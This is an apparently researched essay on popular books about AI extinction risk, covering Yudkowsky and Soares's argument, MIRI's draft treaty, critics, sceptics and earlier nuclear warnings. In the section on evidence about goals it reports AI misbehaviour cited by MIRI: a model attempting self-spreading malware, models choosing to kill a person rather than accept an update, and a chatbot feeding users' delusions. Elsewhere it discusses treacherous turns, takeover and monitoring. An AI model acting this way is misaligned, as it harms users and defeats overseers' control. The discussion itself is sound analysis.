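Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. That limit is twice the one in the book. Running continuously at their full rated speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations, so an owner below the limit could hardly break the ban quickly or by accident. Collier notes that the leading companies train on tens of thousands of chips. With 20,000 H100s, a company would reach that level in about 14 hours.

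The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is sensible in a treaty because it names what the parties want to prevent. In an argument, it would unfairly assume what critics doubt, that a very clever machine could destroy humanity.

The hardest part of the proposed treaty is dealing with countries that refuse to sign. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that the book calls for military strikes on a rogue state's data centres as a last resort, even if that state threatens nuclear war. He defends this as ordinary arms control, in which governments must at least bluff credibly. He was more bothered that the authors explain in detail how to run a treaty but say little about how to get one. They ask leaders to signal that they would stop if others did, and everyone else to talk, protest and vote. The treaty is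 meant to provide decades of extra time, which the authors tentatively suggest using to make people more intelligent so that they can solve the problem.

MIRI kept working on the draft after the book came out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) opens with the book's thesis and then discusses what governments should do if the chance of extinction is "only" 10 percent. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) lays out fifteen articles with the same training limits as the website.

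The question about 10 percent matters because a reader can think Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident in their title's claim and still support the treaty, if a one-in-ten chance of extinction seems enough to justify a halt. Alexander argues that people who multiply out all the uncertain steps still find it hard to get the risk of disaster within the next decade below 5 or 10 percent. Even so, he prefers to prepare and watch rather than stop research now, and he thinks delay may carry risks too. At those odds, the dispute is largely about what would be lost by halting and whether there will be a clear warning before it's too late.

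### The campaign

Soares announced the book in May 2025, four months before publication. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, he told readers of an online forum that 10,000 advance orders would give it a good chance of reaching the bestseller list and that 20,000 "would be a big deal". He said orders placed before the print runs in June and July would help most, because they affect how many copies the publisher prints and how prominently shops display them. He asked people with famous friends to seek endorsements and offered to coordinate the timing of posts by anyone with a large following.

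Others passed on the request for early orders, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he told his readers that early orders would help the book become "part of The Discourse". Several forum members complained about the cover, which one had at first mistaken for that of a self-published book.

By publication day on 16 September, MIRI had prepared discussion questions for reading groups and was offering to help organise them, which might include providing copies of the book. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* suggests buying a few copies as Christmas gifts and reminds supporters that advance orders and first-week sales are counted together. MIRI's *Media Kit* puts the campaign's photos and backgrounds in the public domain. Soares went on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist,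 while the New York Times profiled Yudkowsky and The Atlantic printed part of a chapter.

MIRI warned supporters against buying copies just to inflate sales figures. Even so, a campaign that concentrates sales in one week makes a bestseller ranking harder to interpret, because the ranking partly reflects how well MIRI organised people who already agreed with the book.

The endorsements surprised even the campaigners. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* lists Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the geneticist George Church and several former national security officials. Some of them did not endorse the title's full claim. Bernanke recommended the book as an account of risks that advanced AI "could pose". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction,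 but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official, accepted the book's main claim. The post also reports that many people in Congress and the executive branch declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

### Why the authors are so blunt

Yudkowsky expected the title to put some people off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," he told Albergotti (2025) in the Semafor article *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, whom Soares quotes, argues for speaking plainly because many people don't know about the danger and some who do are afraid of looking silly. He says this fear would go away if public figures spoke openly.

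In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says he thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a person who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches others to treat the belief as shameful.

Most people who work on AI safety take the opposite approach and talk about transparency and sensible rules, partly to stay on good terms with companies and officials. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander observes that each side honestly believes its position and also thinks it makes better publicity. MIRI once answered "moral clarity" when he asked why he should fund it over better-connected groups.

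Alexander had also wrongly doubted Yudkowsky's judgement before, when Yudkowsky spent his time writing a Harry Potter story to promote clear thinking. Alexander still meets students at MIT who admit in private that the story brought them into AI safety. But it worked on clever young people who enjoyed very long fan fiction, so its success is not much of a guide to what works on voters or senators. Six months after the book appeared, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Soares by remarking that the public had moved on from the topic of extinction, though this was the interviewer's impression and not a measurement.

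### The evidence about goals

The harshest detailed reply is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They have a commercial interest in the debate as founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world. When they looked for evidence in the chapter on why AI will have the wrong goals, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about Mink, and effectively no experimental research. They argue that a theory about today's training methods should predict something about today's machines.

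The website does offer evidence in MIRI's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to write self-spreading malware. In a test scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models chose, or acted out choosing, to kill a person rather than accept an update. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT fed users' delusions. MIRI argues that such cases fit a theory of "alien drives".

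Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list has a human precedent, since Hitler was a person and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. They add that the listed behaviour is rare.

They are right that MechaHitler is a poor example of an alien mind, though the same web page has stranger examples. A version of Claude playing Minecraft kept walling other players into a small box to protect them. But the argument's third step requires only that an AI have goals its developers didn't choose, whether or not those goals are alien, and the list supports MIRI on that point. OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to encourage delusions, but it did, even though ChatGPT will explain, if asked, that doing so is harmful. Ernest Davis had thought that a machine that understood morality would be easy to make moral, but here a machine has that understanding and still behaves badly.

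The fourth step, from an unchosen goal to extinction, holds only if the goal leaves no room for people, and the recorded cases don't establish that. Collier points out that flattery has an ordinary explanation, since it keeps users coming back and makes money. A superintelligent flatterer might do terrible things to people and still want them alive, as in the first Mink story, where everyone is kept in a cage.

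The argument therefore relies heavily on a comparison with evolution, which Barnett and colleagues dispute. They point out that natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every number in the network. They think training resembles bringing up a child, who will very probably consider lending at interest immoral if everybody around them does. Kraus adds that no engineer could pause evolution, run some tests and change course.

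These differences make it more likely that developers get roughly what they train for, but they don't settle the matter, because training can only reward what developers observe. A child also starts with a human brain, which is good at absorbing human values. The comparison with evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another, but it doesn't show that this nearly always happens, and the book's title is justified only if it does.

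MIRI also argues in its defence that friendly conduct is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could say the same of a colleague who brings biscuits to the office, since the colleague might be planning to poison everyone. This reply overlooks why people trust the colleague. They know a great deal about human beings, including how seldom they poison each other, and have no such record for superintelligent machines.

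But MIRI uses the evidence unevenly. On the same page, it warns against assuming that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence. If they don't, the malware and the blackmail are no better evidence about superintelligence than the good manners are. Collier is right, on this point, to call the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith says he thinks an AI with alien motives might still be safe because it might reliably refuse to seize power. He is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but shares their alarm at the idea of having to try it.

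### One attempt or many

Collier's main objection is about how fast AI will advance. She argues that the book's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test" is true only if AI leaps from harmless to overwhelming, so that researchers learn nothing useful about the strong system from working on weaker ones. Yet the book gives such a leap only two sentences, in its introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years in that range.

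Yudkowsky replied to an early version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. He has a point, because however slowly AI improves, there will be a first time when a system could win if it tried, and nobody can rehearse that moment safely. Kraus quotes the authors' view that an AI people can test without risking everyone's lives is working "under a different regime". They compare relying on earlier methods to trusting a spacecraft near Mars because it worked on Earth.

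The speed of AI progress still affects the odds. Barnett and colleagues use Microsoft as an example of an intermediate level of power, since no one can simply switch the company off but it can't conquer the world either. If AI systems spend years at that level, some will probably act against people and fail, and engineers will learn from those failures. The last system that people can test safely would then be much like the first dangerous one. The Mechanize founders also point to OpenAI's models, which became far easier to direct between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found and fixed problems. But gradual progress can't rule out Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well until the balance of power changes. The premise therefore survives in a weaker form, in which there may be one decisive test but people could reach it with a lot of relevant practice.

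A slower pace would also make it harder for the machine to win. Kraus suggests having cheap AI systems read everything a stronger one writes, and tightening security at AI companies and biology laboratories, where Sable met little resistance. Billions of other capable AI agents might also oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the machines might cooperate with each other. Their reply depends on their earlier claim about goals, and someone who doubts that claim has no reason to expect every AI to join a takeover.

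Collier also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to change their minds. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's goals by hand, and he concluded that the AI would kill everyone. The book explains that AIs are "grown, not crafted", so nobody writes their goals by hand, and it comes to the same conclusion. If the old argument was sound, Collier says, the way AIs are made can't be the reason for the danger.

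The authors could fairly answer that there may be two reasons, and that an argument isn't wrong because its author already believed the conclusion. Yudkowsky can also change his mind, since he gave up on building a superintelligence himself. But the history does make his confidence less useful to other people as evidence. Collier notes he has admitted that neural networks surprised him, yet his forecast of doom did not change.

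### The newspapers and magazines

Reviewers writing for general readers mostly judged how the book felt, and several enjoyed it without being convinced. The encyclopedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Ian Leslie of The Observer, who found the book "a lot of fun" for one about human extinction but doubted that superintelligence was imminent or likely to wipe out humanity. Another reviewer felt instinctively that the scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", though he couldn't be sure they were wrong. The New Zealand Herald made it book of the day and asked readers how many chances they wanted to take with the human species. MIRI's staff named the reviews in The Times and the San Francisco Chronicle among their favourites.

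*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile piece in the American libertarian magazine Reason, argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the authors offer a "daisy chain of thought experiments". It also objects to outlawing promising research. The demand for evidence is a reasonable response to the claim that everyone will die, but it is a weaker argument for doing nothing, because people take precautions against many dangers they consider unlikely.

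### Geoffrey Hinton's forthcoming book

The next major warning will come from Geoffrey Hinton, who has a very different reputation. He developed the neural networks behind today's AI and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. His book with the science writer Patchen Barss, *Smarter Than Us*, is due out on 26 January 2027, according to the American bookseller Bulk Bookstore.

Only the publishers' descriptions are available so far. Penguin Random House's description says *Smarter Than Us* will explain why machines may soon surpass people and "what humanity can still do to shape the future". Audible's description is more specific. It says that survival depends on making sure AI systems care about our wellbeing, rather than on dominating them. It calls for safety research, regulation, international collaboration and accountability from companies while people are still in control, but it doesn't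 mention a halt.

If the description is accurate, Hinton and Yudkowsky share a fear but disagree about what can be done. Hinton hopes for a machine that cares about people. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably welcome one, but they explain in their book why nobody knows how to make it.

The publishers are also selling the two books differently. The description of the other English edition, on the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln's page for *Smarter Than Us*, calls Hinton AI's "most authoritative warning voice". MIRI had to draw on the authority of a former central banker and some retired officials.

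## Researchers who wrote against the superintelligence story

Other researchers have written popular books arguing against the superintelligence story. Some argue that superintelligence is very far off, or that present methods will never produce it. Some think the idea is confused, because intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep increasing. Others object mainly to talk of superintelligence, which they say distracts from the harm AI already does and benefits the companies that sell it. Building a new machine could disprove a claim about what machines will never do, but it wouldn't settle this last dispute over whether newspapers should write about extinction or faulty software.

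Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, but rarely about present facts. One host chose all the guests, but the sceptical books fit the same pattern. They mostly described the machines of their day accurately, and their worst mistakes were about what would follow.

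### The lost wallet

In 2019, sceptics could point to a history of failed predictions. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review in The New Atlantis, remarks that every generation since the 1950s has had people predicting human-level AI.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* in 2019. Her main message, in a passage quoted on Goodreads (*Artificial Intelligence Quotes*), is that people overrate advances in AI and underrate the complexity of their own minds. She put superintelligence "far down the list" of near-term worries. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), a newspaper essay partly adapted from the book, she wrote that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries".

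Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, who had reviewed Bostrom's book, made claims that are easier to test. In a chapter of *Rebooting AI* called *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, Marcus and Davis (2019) use a scene from Laura Ingalls Wilder's *Farmer Boy*. A boy called Almanzo asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a wallet. Thompson slaps his pocket, shouts that he has, and counts the $1,500 in it twice when he gets it back.

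Marcus and Davis asked why Thompson slapped his pocket, and whether he knew the wallet was missing before Almanzo spoke. Wilder doesn't say, so the reader has to infer the answers from knowing that people keep wallets in pockets, can drop things without noticing, and can feel a wallet through cloth. Marcus and Davis wrote that no AI yet devised could reliably answer such questions. In November 2018 they had given a leading system four easier ones, and it got two right. It wrongly answered that Mr. Thompson had found the wallet.

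They had similar trouble with Talk to Books, a Google search tool that Ray Kurzweil had presented earlier that year. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty answers identified Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", two did. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did.

Marcus and Davis blamed deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. They said it found correlations but had no direct way to build a sentence's meaning from its parts or bring in background knowledge. They thought machines could learn to read by some other method, but wrote, "Deep learning is not going to solve this problem."

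Deep learning has since solved this problem. The leading chatbots of late 2026 are deep-learning systems, and they answer all the questions about the wallet and explain the slap. The chapter is online, so the questions may have been in the chatbots' training data, but chatbots also handle stories that their users have just made up. Marcus and Davis called it "just fantasy" to ask a voice assistant to compare two newspapers' coverage of the president, but people now make requests like that to chatbots every day.

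Marcus and Davis had reasoned that a machine would need an enormous collection of questions and answers, and that nobody had one. Developers found they could start without it. Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, that a language model learns by repeatedly guessing the next word of a text. A system that has picked up something about wallets can more easily predict the next word of a story about a lost wallet, so models got the background knowledge from the text.

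Their complaint that virtual assistants were "never fully reliable" has held up better. In her 2026 essay, Mitchell describes AI abilities as "jagged", because a system can do advanced mathematics and then fail at something a child could do. One of her examples is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. He has 190 kiwis, since the small ones still count. Every model the researchers tested did worse when they added irrelevant details like the small kiwis. Companies have since released much stronger models, so this result is weak evidence about models in late 2026.

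Paid work is a harder test for AI than school arithmetic. In an April 2026 article on how AI might overtake people at work, the research group MIT FutureTech cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. It also cited evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, so that failure rate may not last.

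Marcus and Davis were better at judging what a job involves than at judging AI methods. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Ten years later, Mitchell reports a shortage of radiologists. *Rebooting AI* gives part of the explanation. A radiologist also connects the image with the patient's history, which software that only spots tumours doesn't do.

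### Larson and the art of guessing

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, published *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. His argument concerns abductive inference, which means guessing the explanation that best fits what someone has seen. A mechanic who hears a squeal and suspects the fan belt is doing it. No rule guarantees the answer, as in deduction, and the mechanic isn't generalising from a list of cases, as in induction. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, boils the book down to three steps:

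1. A machine needs abductive inference to match human intelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to program abductive inference.
3. So computers do not have human-level intelligence.

Larson's conclusion follows only if machines can do only what people know how to program. Language models are a counterexample. Engineers still can't write rules for holding a conversation, but training has produced systems that can hold one. The same seems to be true of guessing at explanations. A coding agent given a crash report suggests a likely cause, tests it, and tries another if the first is wrong. These agents find the fault often enough for programmers to rely on them. Larson could reply that they only imitate inference, but then it is unclear what result would count against his view.

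Larson also wrote that researchers applying narrow AI more widely were just "picking the low-hanging fruit". The Next Web's (2021) account of the book gives three examples of what the technology behind narrow AI didn't address: basic conversation, simple household chores and common sense. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, could hold a basic conversation. Larson has been right so far about chores. Common sense is harder to judge, because chatbots usually show it but sometimes fail badly.

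Mitchell had similarly written in her book that a pile of narrow intelligences would never add up to a general one. That may well be true, but developers instead trained single systems on the very broad task of predicting text.

Her estimate of "centuries" now looks untenable. Campanella (2024) cites a survey of nearly 3,000 AI experts whose combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that a machine would beat people at any cognitive task by 2047. That is 28 years after her essay, and AI has advanced considerably since the survey. "Many decades" could still be right if general AI has to include a body that can cook and clean.

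Stuart Russell's answer to this kind of scepticism didn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on *Human Compatible*, he imagines astronomers finding an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could say how long it would take.

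Russell is right that a distant danger can justify early preparation. But unlike astronomers preparing for an asteroid, researchers in 2019 did not know what kind of thing they were preparing for. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safety mechanisms for general AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Today's language models don't obviously fit Russell's own scheme, which partly supports Littman's point.

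### Sceptics who moved

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind most dramatically. He wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a celebrated book about minds and machines, and later supervised Mitchell's doctorate. Mitchell (2019), *Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a prologue called "Terrified", about Hofstadter's fear at a meeting with Google engineers in May 2014. He was afraid that shallow methods would be enough to produce music and humour, making both seem less profound. In a 2023 interview he went much further, saying that he expected AI to overtake people soon and that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing.

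Live Science lists Marcus among the signers of a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Four years earlier, the publisher of *Rebooting AI*, his book with Davis, had promised readers that with some wisdom they needn't worry about "a future of machine overlords". His signature doesn't show that he, too, had come to expect superintelligence. He had complained for years that the machines were unreliable and that companies were releasing them anyway, which is also a reason to want a pause.

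Mitchell has made concessions more quietly. In the 2026 essay, she accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She still doubts that they understand the world as people do, and thinks benchmarks exaggerate what they can do in practice. This position is easier to defend than a forecast of centuries, but less reassuring, because a machine might do great damage without that kind of understanding.

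Opinion among programmers has shifted faster. 80,000 Hours, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

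Building better machines can't directly refute the claim that "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning. Davis (2014) made a moderate form of this objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom shared Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would pass quickly from a village idiot's level to Einstein's, because that gap is tiny compared with the one between a mouse and a man. Davis accepted the comparison but not the forecast, and he had the stronger argument. He wrote that researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional because there are so few people like him to study.

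Bostrom himself did not insist on a single scale of intelligence. MIRI quotes his suggestion that one could describe a machine by a profile of many separate abilities. It also quotes his remark that we would have no idea what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do, because it might only be very good at IQ tests.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, took the objection furthest, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's standard people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to an animal that survives only because people allow it.

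To see why the reply works, suppose one mind counts as smarter than another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Then most pairs of minds can't be ranked. A machine that can't taste soup wouldn't count as smarter than a cook who can, however good it is at programming, planning and persuasion. But a contest for power would depend on those three skills far more than on tasting soup. Kelly's objection is a good reason not to rate a machine's intelligence from one to ten, but it gives no reason to think the machine is safe.

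Mitchell's objection in 2019 was almost the opposite of Kelly's. She argued that the parts of human intelligence, including emotions, desires and a sense of self, are so tightly connected that nobody can separate them. In her view, a machine with general intelligence would develop its goals together with the rest of its intelligence, by living in human society, and its common sense would restrain it. She was replying to Russell's example of a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by getting rid of people. She thought a machine capable of that would have too much social judgement to do it, though she admitted that she couldn't prove this.

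She supported the argument with Hofstadter's question in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* about whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered "perhaps not", because people can't use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking program might have no better access to its circuits. He was half right. Language models make mistakes in long multiplication when they work it out in words, much as people do. But developers let them write and run small programs that give the answer almost at once, so a system can combine a broad range of abilities with a computer's speed.

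Mitchell's later essay also weakens the argument of her earlier one. In 2019 she described general intelligence as a package, but in 2026 she describes machines that can be good at one task and bad at another when a human would be good at both. If a machine can be excellent at advanced mathematics and poor at simple sums, it might also be excellent at planning and indifferent to people. That is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 when it becomes a better driver.

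Davis thought the moral problem was easy enough that he could sketch a solution. He suggested choosing some admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of. MIRI objected that programmers would first have to translate ideas such as "disapprove" into code. That part of the reply is out of date, because anyone can now type Davis's rule into a chatbot, which will understand the rule but may not follow it.

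Davis opposed the other side's remedies less than his tone suggests. He wanted every machine to have an off switch that it could not block, perhaps one that set off a small grenade inside it. He also had "no objection" to restrictions that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence, though he thought they would not need to affect any work for the foreseeable future. Yudkowsky and Soares want much the same restrictions but think they need to affect work now.

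### Whether the story serves the industry

*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mostly about products that don't work. It mainly criticizes programs that supposedly predict which defendants will commit another crime or which applicants will do well in a job. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss extinction, arguing that the danger lies in what people do with AI. They would rather strengthen the likely targets of an attack, such as computer networks, than try to stop AI from becoming powerful. They have since called AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will change society profoundly, but over decades, as earlier technologies did.

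Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, are much harsher in *The AI Con* (2025). They treat "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of different technologies. In their view, people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction belong to the same movement, because both tell the public that the product is immensely powerful. Like Weizenbaum, they want people to refuse some uses of computers altogether, and they recommend ridicule as a tactic.

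Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute where Hanna works, has announced her own book, *Deep Unlearning*, for February 2027. According to Swoboda and colleagues, in 2023 she called the extinction story a diversion by people who also put large sums into AI companies.

The complaint is older than ChatGPT. In his essay *Artificial Stupidity*, the literary scholar Falk (2020) blames bestsellers by Kurzweil, Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell for making people worry about brilliant machines when stupid ones are already doing harm. He describes an image-recognition program that has 1,000 categories and assigns every picture to one of them, even when none fits. Similar programs identify people at airports. Falk has a good point about the programs, but his evidence that fear of superintelligence dominates the public imagination is the box office of Marvel's superhero films,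 and people can enjoy a film about a murderous robot without fearing real ones.

Swoboda and colleagues examine whether the superintelligence story takes attention from present harms and whether it makes money for AI companies, two claims that need separate evidence. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also growing. The researchers think ChatGPT explains the investment more simply than that talk does, because it attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. Company executives signed a well-known statement about extinction in 2023, but so did many academics and others who don't share their financial interests. One of the paper's writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

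A 2023 statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is better evidence for the charge than investment totals. He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was a decision-maker himself, although he may have enjoyed teasing Yudkowsky, who wants to close his company. If Altman was right, the warnings helped to create the industry they were about, years before the investment boom that Swoboda and colleagues discuss.

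The charge that warnings about superintelligence are a sales technique fits executives better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty that would ban the AI companies' main line of business. It is hard to see what an AI company would gain if governments agreed to it. An executive who talks about extinction in thirty years may face fewer questions about the product on sale now, and may find it easier to discuss a distant danger than a lawsuit.

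Russell replies that pointing out dangers is ordinary engineering. Nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being "against electricity", and he argues that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima prevented much of the nuclear industry's growth. He also denies that present and future harms compete for attention. His example of a machine with the wrong objective is the social-media algorithm that learns to get more clicks by changing what its users want. If he is right that wrong objectives cause both kinds of harm, the same research would help with both. It would help less with police use of face recognition, where the machine may do exactly what its owners want.

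Sceptics can have interests as well. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares AI researchers who dismiss the danger to tobacco companies that denied the harm of smoking. The comparison has some force against people whose salaries depend on building AI, but none against Bender or Gebru, who criticise the industry. Yampolskiy also discounts the opinions of outsiders and of AI experts who don't specialise in safety, which leaves mostly the opinions of people who chose their careers because they already believed in the risk.

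The question about attention concerns readers, so neither side can settle it by asking who profits. Researchers have since tested it experimentally.

### Books that promise benefits

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote *The Master Algorithm* (2015) to explain machine learning to the public. He describes five schools of researchers, each with its own favourite method, and imagines one algorithm that would combine their methods and could learn anything that can be learned from data. He hoped this algorithm would help cure cancer. Most of the progress since then has come from neural networks, the method of one of the five schools.

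Domingos thought a superintelligent machine had no chance of taking over, because computers have no will of their own and pursue the goals that people give them. He joked that the trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and already run the world. Russell's remark that a dead machine can't fetch the coffee is an answer to the argument about will, because even a machine pursuing a goal that people gave it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

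Eleven years later, AI researcher and entrepreneur Richard Socher makes the bolder promise that AI will bring a century's worth of scientific breakthroughs within ten years, according to the publisher's description of *The Eureka Machine* (Socher, 2026). He starts from the problem that science is slowing down while experts specialize ever more narrowly, and he proposes using AI at every stage from hypothesis to experiment. He also predicts a superintelligence that keeps improving itself until it reaches theoretical limits.

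That is Good's intelligence explosion with an upper limit, presented favorably. The description mentions drug development, simulated cells and machines that read dreams, but not how anyone would control the superintelligence. It opens with an endorsement from Kevin Kelly, who had called the idea of a machine smarter than humans meaningless.

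## Scientist-authors on nuclear weapons, pesticides, population, nanotechnology and gene editing

No one can check the AI books' claims about superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet. But scientists have written popular warnings about other technologies and dangers since 1946, and most of those books are old enough for historians to have studied what happened next.

### Nuclear weapons

Early in 1946, a few months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, *One World or None* explained the atomic bomb to general readers. One contributor, H. H. Arnold, was the head of the US Army Air Forces, but most of the others were scientists, including Niels Bohr. Several, including Robert Oppenheimer, had helped to build the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project had just founded, produced the book and priced it at a dollar. It sold about 100,000 copies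 and became a New York Times bestseller.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) sets out the movement's two premises. Any technically advanced country could repeat the work, so there was no secret to protect, and one aircraft with one bomb could destroy a city, so there was no defence. The scientists concluded that countries had to control atomic energy together. Albert Einstein went further in his essay. According to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, he was "convinced there is only one way out", a supranational organisation that could make war impossible. Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described a similar bomb exploding over New York.

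The scientists got much of what they wanted at home. In the autumn of 1945 they went to Washington to fight a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say over atomic energy. Congress passed a different bill, which became law in August 1946 and put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Alice Kimball Smith's history of the movement, *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), is largely about scientists talking to senators and journalists in person. *One World or None* came out months after those talks began, so it probably helped a campaign that was already under way. The new law also imposed strict secrecy, with the death penalty for the worst breaches, although the scientists had argued that there was no secret to keep.

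They failed abroad. Oppenheimer helped to write a State Department report in March 1946 that proposed an international authority to own the world's dangerous atomic materials and plants. The United States took a revised version to the United Nations in June, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Oppenheimer's best chance to shape policy came from a seat on a committee, which he would have had without the book. His career as an adviser ended in 1954, after he had recommended against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

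The scientists also wanted to reach people who would never read essays by physicists. Smithsonian Magazine (2023) describes Oppenheimer and William Higinbotham, the federation's first chairman, asking War Advertising Council officials for help with publicity. Oppenheimer thought playing down the terror of the bomb would be a mistake, because that terror gave countries a unique opportunity to change how they dealt with each other.

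The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists' appeal to fear partly backfired. In Entman's terms, they persuaded the public about the problem but could not control which remedy people favored. A frightened reader could decide that the world needed an international authority, or that America needed more bombs than the Russians.

The contributors predicted technology fairly well. Louis Ridenour predicted cruise missiles and saw how hard it would be to shoot missiles down. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, which supported the claim that the secret of the bomb would not last, though spies had helped. But none of the contributors foresaw the cold war. They imagined several wary powers in shifting alliances, and expected deterrence to be much less reliable than it seems to have been.

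### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is a predicted effect of nuclear war that nobody has observed. In theory, bombs dropped on cities would start enormous fires, and some of the smoke would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. The smoke would block sunlight and cool the land, and harvests would fail in countries that had taken no part in the war.

Ehrlich, Sagan and colleagues presented the theory of nuclear winter to the public in *The Cold and the Dark* (1984), the record of a Washington conference the previous autumn that involved more than 200 scientists. Its library catalogue entry lists a closing dialogue between American and Soviet scientists. Carl Sagan, an astronomer and the best-known scientist on American television, co-wrote the main research paper with four others, but Smithsonian Magazine describes his part in it as largely "greasing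 the wheels". When the head of a NASA laboratory objected to the work because he feared annoying the Reagan administration, Sagan got him to back down. The public nevertheless associated the theory with Sagan alone, mainly because he had written about it in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine.

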